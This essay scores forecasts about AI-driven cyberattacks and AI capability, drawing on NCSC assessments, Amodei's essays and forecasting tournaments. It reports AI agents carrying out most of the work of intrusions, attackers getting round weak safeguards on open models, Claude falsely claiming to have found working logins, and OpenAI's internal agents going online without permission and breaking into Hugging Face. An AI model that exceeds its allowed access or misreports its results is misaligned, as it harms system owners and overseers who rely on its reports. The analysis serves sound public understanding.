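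A year later the evidence clearly favored Hutchins, as no well-known breach had been attributed to ChatGPT. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using OpenAI's models, mostly to research targets, translate documents, fix code and draft phishing messages. OpenAI said GPT-4 gave them "only limited, incremental capabilities".

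That judgement lasted less than two years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026). Security Management's *A Recent Cyberattack Nearly Ran Itself* puts the AI's share of the work at 80 to 90%. The AI identified weak points, stole login details, moved deeper into connected systems and wrote notes so that another team could take over, while people mostly supervised.

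The attack did much less damage than one might expect from its level of automation. Anthropic said the attackers got into only a few of the targets, and that Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that didn't work. The attackers were spying, so the victims lost information, but no one lost power.

Chris Murphy, a US senator, responded to the report by writing that AI "is going to destroy us" sooner than people thought unless regulation became a priority at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture" and were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The report gave little evidence for the harm Murphy described, but the evidence about attackers' use of AI that LeCun dismissed turned out to be a good guide to the next year, when attackers adopted AI agents widely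 and often ran them on open models.

### The warnings of 2026

By the summer, government agencies were forecasting change much sooner. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years". Computer Weekly's headline, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), turned this into a forecast of AI-powered attacks, which had already happened at least seven months earlier.

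That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most advanced models now posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity, with possible disruption of financial systems and critical infrastructure, The Free Press Journal reported. An open letter about a "limited window" to prepare later drew more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Neither the essay's claim nor the letter's has a threshold or a deadline.

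The most dramatic forecast came on 12 September, when Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It mainly proposed that companies improve AI models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. News reports picked up his forecast that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). According to Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026), Amodei meant a stronger version of the internal OpenAI agents that had gone onto the internet without permission that July and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

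Amodei described a capability and hedged with "could". Journalists moved his claim closer to a forecast of harm. The headline on Franzen's article leaves out "be capable of". So does Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, who reported a warning that swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months. Wilson went further, describing public transport breaking down and industrial plants exploding in 2027.

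Even the careful version is hard to check. "Taking over" might mean controlling most of the world's connected computers, or only being able to get into them. "The entire internet" is a very high threshold, which almost nothing could meet. An auditor might ask instead:

*By 12 September 2027, will AI agents have taken control of at least 10 million computers in one campaign without their owners' permission?*

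Self-spreading programs without AI have occasionally reached a large part of the internet. The Morris worm of 1988 is usually said to have reached some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the computers then online, though that number was a rough guess. In 2003 a worm called Slammer infected most of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes, and Conficker infected millions from late 2008. AI agents could look for a different way into each computer, whereas those worms used one flaw or a handful. But running a capable AI model takes far more computing power than running a worm, so a swarm of agents couldn't run a full copy of the model on every machine it reached.

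The question is whether the takeover happens, so a "no" wouldn't prove Amodei wrong about capability. Testing capability would take an experiment on a closed network built to resemble the internet.

### The professionals who call it a distraction

The September essay irritated many security professionals. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told Wilson that the threat falls short of what people like to imagine but is "worse than most people realise". Lee and others think that talk of theoretical worst cases distracts from the states and criminals who already use AI to attack at a pace the world isn't ready for. Specialists quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) made the related argument that organisations can test for the risks from language models and largely control them with familiar security measures.

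In *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026), the security trainer Rob T. Lee proposed a test of whether people believe the forecasts of doom. After the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not unreasonable", Lee asked who was cashing out their retirement savings. The question is funny, but it is a weak test, because people who believe in a 10% chance of disaster still have, by their own estimate, a 90% chance of needing a pension.

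These people call worst-case talk a distraction, which is a claim about where to direct attention and money. That claim could be right even if a catastrophe came later, so it is not a forecast that nothing will happen. Robert Lee's statement also includes a warning, which fits the autumn of 2026 better than either extreme.

### What happened in the autumn of 2026

On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

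Three weeks later, three of Horne's officials wrote that AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September, so part of what he had forecast was already under way when he gave the speech. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the harm to victims ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an attack. Developers originally made them for security teams to test their own defences. Skinner reports that the FBI has traced attacks using the best-known framework, ARTEX, back to at least August, in industries including banking, energy and healthcare. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that ARTEX was reportedly behind an October incident that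 compromised the European Commission.

According to the British officials, the AI frameworks work faster than people, search every exposed system, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run. They also make a lot of noise on a network, which helps defenders notice them, though someone could build a quieter one. The officials wrote that the tools gave attackers "no new capability" that a typical attacker couldn't already get, yet also described an "uplift in capability". Both can be true if AI gives attackers more attempts rather than new methods. For example, a password left online by mistake might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes.

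At a conference that November, CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui described an attacker who chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and told an AI model to find a way in, with hardly any other instructions. After 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's website handled database requests. Loui said CrowdStrike was following dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to AI, and that some use older open models whose safeguards are easy to get around. Hutchins's 2023 argument is therefore out of date, because the instructions Loui described took very little skill.

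The rise was steepest in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, after fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com. That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are suspected AI attacks, but this is weaker evidence than the British officials' casework. A single flaw in widely used software could also lead hundreds of companies to file reports within days.

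The FBI's warning of 5 December shows that the attacks weren't limited to Britain and Japan, though it doesn't name any victims or give a figure for the damage.

### Harm without AI, and harm from defence

In October hackers turned up the temperature in the refrigeration systems of several French supermarkets, thawing the food. Of that autumn's attacks, this one most resembled an old cyber-doom scenario, but it did not involve AI. Horne said the systems were old, directly connected to the internet and still using their default passwords, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). His staff worked through the night to reach British organisations with the same equipment.

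The November outages, which hit JPMorgan and the US Federal Aviation Administration as well as Microsoft, caused more alarm. Officials mostly blamed technical faults, but Johnson reports that some of the outages appear to have come from the rush to install fixes for flaws that AI had found. If so, AI contributed to the damage through the people defending the systems, which few of the forecasts had mentioned as a possibility.

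The disruption caused by AI finding software flaws may be worthwhile. In late October governments and companies hurried to fix two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws with AI's help, and attackers could have used them to take control of web servers without a password. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the next few years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes later fires dangerous.

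Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. David Chismon, one of the three British officials, expects it to help attackers more in the short term, because automatic defences aren't mature enough to rely on. His agency argues in its annual review that defenders will keep the structural advantage, since they own the systems and can change them. Both views could be right if AI favours attackers at first and defenders later, so a forecast needs to state which period it covers.

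### Do the yearly totals show a rise?

The NCSC publishes the number of reports it receives each year, the number of incidents that needed its help, and how many of those it rated "nationally significant". Each year runs from September to August.

| Year | Reports | Needed support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 |
| 2023–24 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2024–25 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
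| 2025–26 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The figures for 2024–25 led to headlines about a 130% increase, including Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). A year later, in the year AI agents arrived, the number had fallen by 61%, to below its level of two years before. If the rise proved that the threat had grown sharply, the fall would prove that it had then shrunk sharply.

Neither conclusion is safe, because the number of reports and the number of incidents that needed support changed far less than the number of significant ones. About a fifth of supported incidents were nationally significant in 2023–24, nearly half in 2024–25, and about a quarter after that. Staff may have graded incidents differently in 2024–25, or a few campaigns may have hit many important organisations at once. The totals don't show which explanation is right. The label "nationally significant" also covers several grades. CPO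 Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* notes that only 18 of the 204 were "highly significant" and that not all such incidents reach the top grade, a national cyber emergency.

The latest year ended on 31 August 2026, just before the rise that the agency's officials described, so the 80 incidents are not evidence for or against their account. The first yearly total to cover that period will appear in late 2027.

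Journalists sometimes change the numbers too. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gave a rate of 40 a month. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) covered the same speech but reported just over 200 incidents in twelve months, about 17 a month, and linked only about 75% of them to hostile states. Telecompaper's figure fits better with a total of 337 supported incidents of all kinds in a year.

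American totals need the same care. The FBI's best-known figure, $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024, is mostly fraud, such as fake investments. The annual total could therefore rise because of fraud even if attacks on computer systems stayed level.

### Who was right

| Forecast | Level | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartau (1991) and Panetta (2012), a Pearl Harbor by computer | Harm | Has not happened |
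| Rid (2012), no cyber war | Harm | Right so far, on a narrow definition |
| Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine (2022) | Harm | Attacks came but had little military effect |
| BlackBerry survey (2023), an attack credited to ChatGPT within a year | Use | Too early |
| Hutchins (2023), chatbots can't write malware for the unskilled | Capability | Right at first, then out of date |
| Five Eyes (June 2026), assumptions out of date in months | Capability and use | Right |
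| Amodei (September 2026), a swarm capable of taking over the internet | Capability | Open until September 2027 |
| Horne (November 2026), an unprecedented rise in incidents | Use | A marked rise, not yet shown to be unprecedented |

AI's ability to attack computer systems has risen very fast. On 1 December the British agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which is about the most advanced models. A week earlier its officials had stressed that attackers' tools were doing nothing new, but they were describing the cheap models that criminals use. Criminals will probably have something similar to the advanced models before long, as open models catch up. People who expected rapid progress in capability were right, and those who judged later years by the weak chatbots of 2023 were too dismissive.

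Use has also grown quickly, from state hackers asking a chatbot to fix their code in early 2024 to dozens of groups using agents in late 2026. The agencies that forecast this growth also described it well. The NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), expected AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals, which matches what its officials later reported. Its graded forecasts for 2028 can't be scored yet.

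Nobody has shown a catastrophic harm from an AI-driven attack. The known damage consists of stolen data, compromised systems and outages, and no published estimate puts any single AI attack near the cost of NotPetya. This supports Lawson, Robert Lee and the other professionals who expected serious but manageable trouble over everyone who, since 1991, has described a national collapse as imminent.

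The evidence is weaker for the next few years than for the last 35. A catastrophic attack would have to get into many important systems, do lasting damage in many places at once, and keep going faster than people can repair things. AI has made the first step much easier, and it could remove the shortage of skilled labour that Bateman thought had slowed Russia down. There is much less evidence that it helps with wrecking physical equipment or preventing repairs. A forecaster who relies only on the long record of failed warnings could miss a change in these later steps. The first signs of such a change would probably be attacks in which AI agents shut down power, water or hospitals for days.

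## Scoring forecasts that came with probabilities

Britain's NCSC published assessments of how AI will change cyberattacks in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Its analysts take their probability words from the UK intelligence community's probability yardstick.

Scoring a forecast requires a single probability, so the scores below use the middle of each band, which is 30% for "unlikely", 65% for "likely", 85% for "highly likely" and 97.5% for "almost certain". Another number from the same band would rarely change a score much. For example, if the event doesn't happen, an "unlikely" forecast scores 0.06 at the bottom of its band and 0.12 at the top.

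### Six judgments from 2024 and 2025

Four of the judgments below come from the January 2024 assessment, and three of those had two years to come true. The other two come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025).

| Date | Judgment | Term and band | Outcome by December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Almost certain, 95% or more | Probably yes | 0.0006 |
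| January 2024 | AI will contribute to the global ransomware threat | Likely, 55–75% | Yes | 0.12 |
| January 2024 | "More advanced uses" of AI will happen before 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | None known | 0.09 |
| January 2024 | Only attackers who are already capable will get better at writing malware and finding flaws | Highly likely, 80–90% | Probably no | 0.72 |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will appear "to 2027" | Unlikely, 25–35% | Disputed | 0.09 or 0.49 |
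| May 2025 | AI tools will give a wider range of attackers the ability to break into systems | Highly likely, 80–90% | Yes | 0.02 |

The forecast about volume and impact is hard to resolve, even though it looks like the safest. The NCSC suggested that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. Over the following year it received fewer incident reports, while the number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled. AI may have made both numbers higher than they would otherwise have been, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

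The ransomware forecast came true. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had threatened to publish their data unless they paid. "Likely" was cautious, because the same assessment stated that ransomware groups were already using AI to research targets and to write phishing messages and code.

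The NCSC's forecast that "more advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025" also did well. The NCSC didn't define "more advanced", but it gave generating advanced malware as an example. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations misusing its models that year and had seen no meaningful breakthrough in anyone's ability to create new malware. A state could have used AI in secret without OpenAI or anyone else noticing, so an auditor can say only that no such use before 2025 is known. AI's capability was further along than its known use by attackers. In November 2024, Google announced that one of its AI agents had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

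The worst score is for the NCSC's judgment that any improvement in writing malware and finding flaws would "highly likely be restricted" to attackers who were already capable. In the same August 2025 report, Anthropic described a person selling ransomware for $400 to $1,200 who apparently couldn't have built it without AI, and one counterexample is enough to make "restricted" false. The judgment could be read more loosely, as saying that unskilled attackers would gain much less than skilled ones, and the score then falls from 0.72 to 0.02. The 2024 text supports both sides. Its summary table gave novice criminals a "moderate uplift" in malware and exploits and organised crime groups only a "minimal" one, which is hard to reconcile with a restriction to already capable attackers.

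If an auditor resolves both disputed judgments in the NCSC's favour, the average score for the six judgments is 0.06, which is very good. If both go against it, the average is 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

### What counts as fully automated

The forecast about automated attacks is the most interesting of the six because its 30% probability leaves substantial uncertainty and it concerns the change that worries people most. Its score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if no such attack happens in time and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if one does. In general, the two scores differ by 1 − 2f, where f is the forecast, so the way a dispute over the outcome is settled would not affect the score of a 50% forecast but changes this one by 0.40.

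| What the auditor counts | Closest case | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly everything while people supervise | Chinese state-sponsored campaign using Claude Code, 2025 | Yes | 0.49 |
| A person names the target and AI does the rest, by any method | Break-in at a healthcare organisation in Argentina, 2026 | Yes | 0.49 |
| No person intends the attack at all | OpenAI's internal agents breaking into Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, if an unintended break-in is an attack | 0.49 |
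| AI alone runs an operation as sophisticated as a state's, from start to finish | None public | No so far | 0.09 |

The loosest of these definitions doesn't fit the NCSC's wording, because an attack that people supervise isn't "fully" automated. The Argentine case is a stronger counterexample, because the attacker gave the AI hardly any instructions and the NCSC had written that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop". But the AI got in through a flaw in how a website handled database requests. Exploiting such flaws is one of the oldest hacking techniques, so few professionals would call the attack advanced. It is also unclear whether the AI did anything once it was inside.

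The strictest reading is closest to what the NCSC wrote, since its analysts included both "fully" and "advanced", and on that reading 0.09 is the better score for now. The outcome could still change from "no" to "yes" before the deadline, which is unclear because "to 2027" could mean the start of that year, only weeks away, or the end of it.

The NCSC wrote that the *development* of such attacks was unlikely, which is also ambiguous, because it could mean that attackers would carry them out or only that the ability would exist somewhere. The public evidence described above applies to the first reading. The case for "yes" is much stronger on the second, because the NCSC itself announced a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability on 1 December 2026.

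The NCSC could easily have avoided the problem in 2025 by naming the person or body who would decide.

### Judgments too safe to teach anything

The NCSC's analysts used "almost certain" or "almost certainly" 9 times in the 2024 assessment and 19 times in the 2025 one, counting repetitions. They used "unlikely" once in each.

Some of the near-certain judgments could hardly turn out false. In 2025 the NCSC was almost certain that keeping pace with the most advanced AI would be critical to cyber resilience over the next decade, and that organisations using AI would need to keep their security up to date. Other near-certain judgments described the present, such as attackers already using AI to research victims. The NCSC gave a "remote chance" that *everyone* would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. No technology reaches everyone in two years, so 2.5% was, if anything, too high.

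These statements may be useful to a company director who hasn't thought about AI, but they are very weak evidence of whether the NCSC can forecast. Including them in an average score also hides mistakes. If the forecast about automated attacks turns out to be wrong, it will score 0.49, but averaging it with nine correct "almost certain" forecasts gives 0.05, which looks like an excellent forecaster's score.

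Forecasts in the middle of the scale are nearly as uninformative, because their scores differ little whatever happens. In 2025 the NCSC judged that there was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or did not change. At 45%, this forecast scores 0.30 if the systems become more vulnerable and 0.20 if they don't.

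Only forecasts that clearly favour one outcome and could plausibly have gone the other way are informative. In the table, these are the forecasts about advanced uses, who would benefit, and full automation. On the readings least favourable to the NCSC, it was too confident in two of these three forecasts that AI would leave skilled people in charge. Two misses are too few to establish a pattern, especially since both would have the same cause, AI that can do more of the work by itself.

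### The breakthrough that the 2024 forecasts left out

In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years covered. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative effect on society, such as human-level general intelligence. It said readers should keep the assumption under review because a breakthrough could greatly affect malware writing and the discovery of unknown flaws.

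Every forecast in the document is conditional on there being no "significant breakthrough" in AI. If that assumption failed, an auditor should set the forecasts aside instead of marking them right or wrong. It probably held until January 2026. Models improved quickly in that time and became able to work as coding agents, but few people would say they had transformed society, and the step change that the NCSC announced in December 2026 came almost a year after the period ended. The scores for 2024 therefore stand. However, nobody defined "significant breakthrough", so an agency that wanted to escape a bad score could have argued that one had occurred.

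The assumption also made the forecasts less useful to a reader who wanted to know what would happen, because it removed the most dangerous possibility before the analysts estimated anything. Such a reader has to add it back:

P(event) = P(event, given no breakthrough) × P(no breakthrough) + P(event, given a breakthrough) × P(breakthrough)

In an invented example, a breakthrough has a 10% chance, and advanced attacks have a 90% chance with one and a 30% chance without one. The total chance of advanced attacks is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, or 36%. A reader who ignores the no-breakthrough condition would use 30%. The difference is small here but grows with the chance of a breakthrough.

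The NCSC dropped the assumption in 2025 and wrote instead that AI was changing fast and "technical surprise is likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means a 55–75% chance. The warning is fair but not much help, since readers can't tell which of the other judgments a surprise would overturn. The 2025 forecasts aren't conditional on the assumption, so the step change of December 2026 counts in their scores.

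### Forecasts for 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028, came out in November 2026 alongside the agency's annual review. The main forecasts from that year haven't resolved yet.

| Forecast | Term | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware | Highly likely | 0.02 | 0.72 |
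| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical goals | Highly likely | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Attackers use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology | Highly likely | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| AI fundamentally changes the goals of hostile actors | Unlikely | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The forecasts about ransomware and old technology are separate, though easy to confuse. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the one about old technology to a parliamentary answer on 8 July and the one about ransomware to the annual review. An attacker could fulfil the July forecast by stealing data from a water company without using ransomware.

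The ransomware forecast changed as people repeated it, even though it used a yardstick term. The NCSC rated it highly likely. ABC News presented it as certain in the headline of *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), but wrote "will likely face" in the opening sentence, which is one step lower on the yardstick. The deadline also changed. Constantin gives it as "by 2028" and EconoTimes as "before 2028", which would end the period on 31 December 2027. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* press release has "within two years", which runs until November 2028. An attack in spring 2028 would therefore meet the press release's deadline but miss the one in EconoTimes.

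"AI-powered malware" needs a definition too. Criminals already write code with AI, and investigators often can't tell from a finished program whether a person or a model wrote it. If AI-written code counts, the forecast is close to certain but hard to confirm. A narrower definition would require the malware to use a model while it runs. Ukraine's computer emergency team described one such program, LameHug, in July 2025, though its makers used it for spying. An auditor might ask:

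*Between 3 November 2026 and 3 November 2028, will the NCSC or the victim confirm a ransomware attack on a British operator of critical infrastructure in which the malware consulted an AI model while it ran?*

Ransomware attacks already disrupt hospitals. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments and operations. It is uncertain whether the next such attack will involve AI in the required way, and whether anyone will announce it.

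The forecast about states is probably too safe, because a Chinese state-sponsored group was already using AI agents in 2025. The main uncertainty is what "routinely" means. In the forecast about goals, NCSC analysts called it "unlikely" that AI would fundamentally change what hostile actors want, which taken literally means a 25–35% chance. Spies and extortionists have wanted the same things for a long time, so the analysts probably meant something nearer 5%. If so, "unlikely" understated their confidence that this wouldn't happen.

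### The Canadian record

Scoring a few hundred of the NCSC's forecasts would show whether its probability terms are generally too cautious or too bold. Canada has a similar set of scored forecasts from its own intelligence analysts.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports. The forecasts came from two teams covering the Middle East and Africa in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which briefs government leaders (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). Alan Barnes had worked at the Secretariat, and David Mandel is a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency.

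The analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, so the forecasts could be scored. An article in Policy Options gives two examples with the sensitive details removed. One was a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The other was a 9 in 10 chance that distrust between a country and an armed group would stop them forming a stronger alliance.

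The analysts did very well on both calibration and discrimination. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and both groups did better on easier questions. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%. If events that an analyst rates at 75% happen 90% of the time, the expected Brier score is (0.75 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11, whereas a forecast of 90% would have an expected score of 0.09. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes removed much of this bias afterwards by shifting the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

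In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. They could score only 2,013 of these. The other 44% or so had no verbal probability that they could convert into a number, even though trained analysts wrote the reports. The scored forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes also tested whether the analysts had merely picked easy topics, and found no support for that explanation.

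These results look much better than those of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study, who were overconfident. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the Canadian work but worried that the two groups were too different to compare. The differences are large, since the Canadian analysts wrote forecasts as part of their job, mostly on subjects they had chosen to report on, whereas Tetlock gave his experts a fixed set of questions.

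In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Tetlock criticise intelligence training that warns analysts about overconfidence but virtually ignores underconfidence. Analysts who hear only that warning may add doubt to everything, making their reports less useful to decision-makers.

Underconfidence and dismissive errors are different mistakes, although both can lead an analyst to call an event "unlikely". Suppose an analyst gives an event a 30% chance. The analyst was underconfident if the evidence supported 10%, but made a dismissive error if it supported 60%. Correcting for one mistake makes the other worse. Applying the Canadian correction to the NCSC's forecast about automated attacks might move it from 30% to 15%, and if the answer turned out to be "yes", the score would worsen from 0.49 to 0.72. Canadian analysts mostly wrote about governments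 and armed groups, which change more slowly than AI does, so a correction based on their record may not suit forecasts about AI.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, so most can't make any such correction. The NCSC's analysts wrote that their May 2025 assessment built on the 2024 one, but they did not publicly review which of the earlier judgments had come true.

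### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best public test of forecasts about AI's abilities comes from a tournament in which participants gave numerical probabilities. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast 172 questions about threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and to try to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and they showed that both groups had badly underestimated AI's abilities.

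Three of the AI questions were about the language model tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal.

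The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Each is scored as a yes-or-no forecast that AI would do as well as it did.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result reached on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Result reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
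| Result reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **0.82** | **24.6%** | **0.58** |

For Olympiad gold, the Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 for the experts. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score. The scores make the two forecasts look more alike than they would to someone preparing for the event, because 2.3% is about 1 in 43 and 8.6% is about 1 in 12.

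Superforecasters and experts would both have scored better on average by answering 50% to all four questions. But this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because someone who underestimates how fast language models improve in general will be wrong on every question about them.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had almost identical accuracy, and the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, equivalent to falling from the middle of the field to the bottom 3%.

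#### Climate technology

The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

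The superforecasters' estimate for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, a difference the overall scores do not show. An official who trusted specialists over generalists because of the AI results would have done worse on carbon capture.

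The climate results also suggest that forecasters don't always underestimate how quickly technology will advance. Researchers can improve a benchmark score in months by training a better model, but improving carbon capture takes years because somebody has to pay for and build a plant. The five steps between making a fake and changing an election result are more like building a plant than training a model, because most of them depend on what people do.

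#### Simple rules

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and predicting no change gets those right.

The same rule would have failed completely on the AI benchmarks, where everything changed. A low average score over a mixed set of questions therefore doesn't show that a method works on the questions that matter. This is another reason to score capability and harm separately.

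Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than any individual's skill did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it didn't beat the extended trend.

#### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

One aim of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly given AI a high chance of causing a disaster by 2100, that would have been a reason to take the danger more seriously, while low estimates would have been somewhat reassuring.

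The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, the more accurate groups did not consistently hold any particular view on long-run risk.

The results so far don't let either side of the debate use superforecasters' record to judge their low estimates of extinction. They gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, but that doesn't show that their extinction estimates are also too low. They underestimated how well AI does mathematics, while the risk of extinction also depends on how AI is used and what harm results. Their good record on other questions doesn't make their extinction estimates reliable either. Only 38 questions have resolved, few of them about AI, and a connection between accuracy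 and extinction estimates might appear over longer periods.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Bostrom's opinion is a strange way to settle such a question, but it lets people who disagree about what the term means agree on how to find the answer. The NCSC's forecast about automated attacks is so hard to score because it has no such agreed test.

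### Virologists' skills, years early

Forecasters also made this kind of capability error when they assessed a threat, in a study of biological risk. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models acquired certain abilities.

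The experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that experts and superforecasters expected models to take until 2030 to reach the abilities they were asked about, but that models reached some of them within months of the survey. One was performance on the virology test, where AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported in April 2025 that leading models were outperforming human scientists. Expert virologists had averaged about 22% on questions chosen to fit their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. By the following winter, the nonprofit NTI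 reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did better than the experts.

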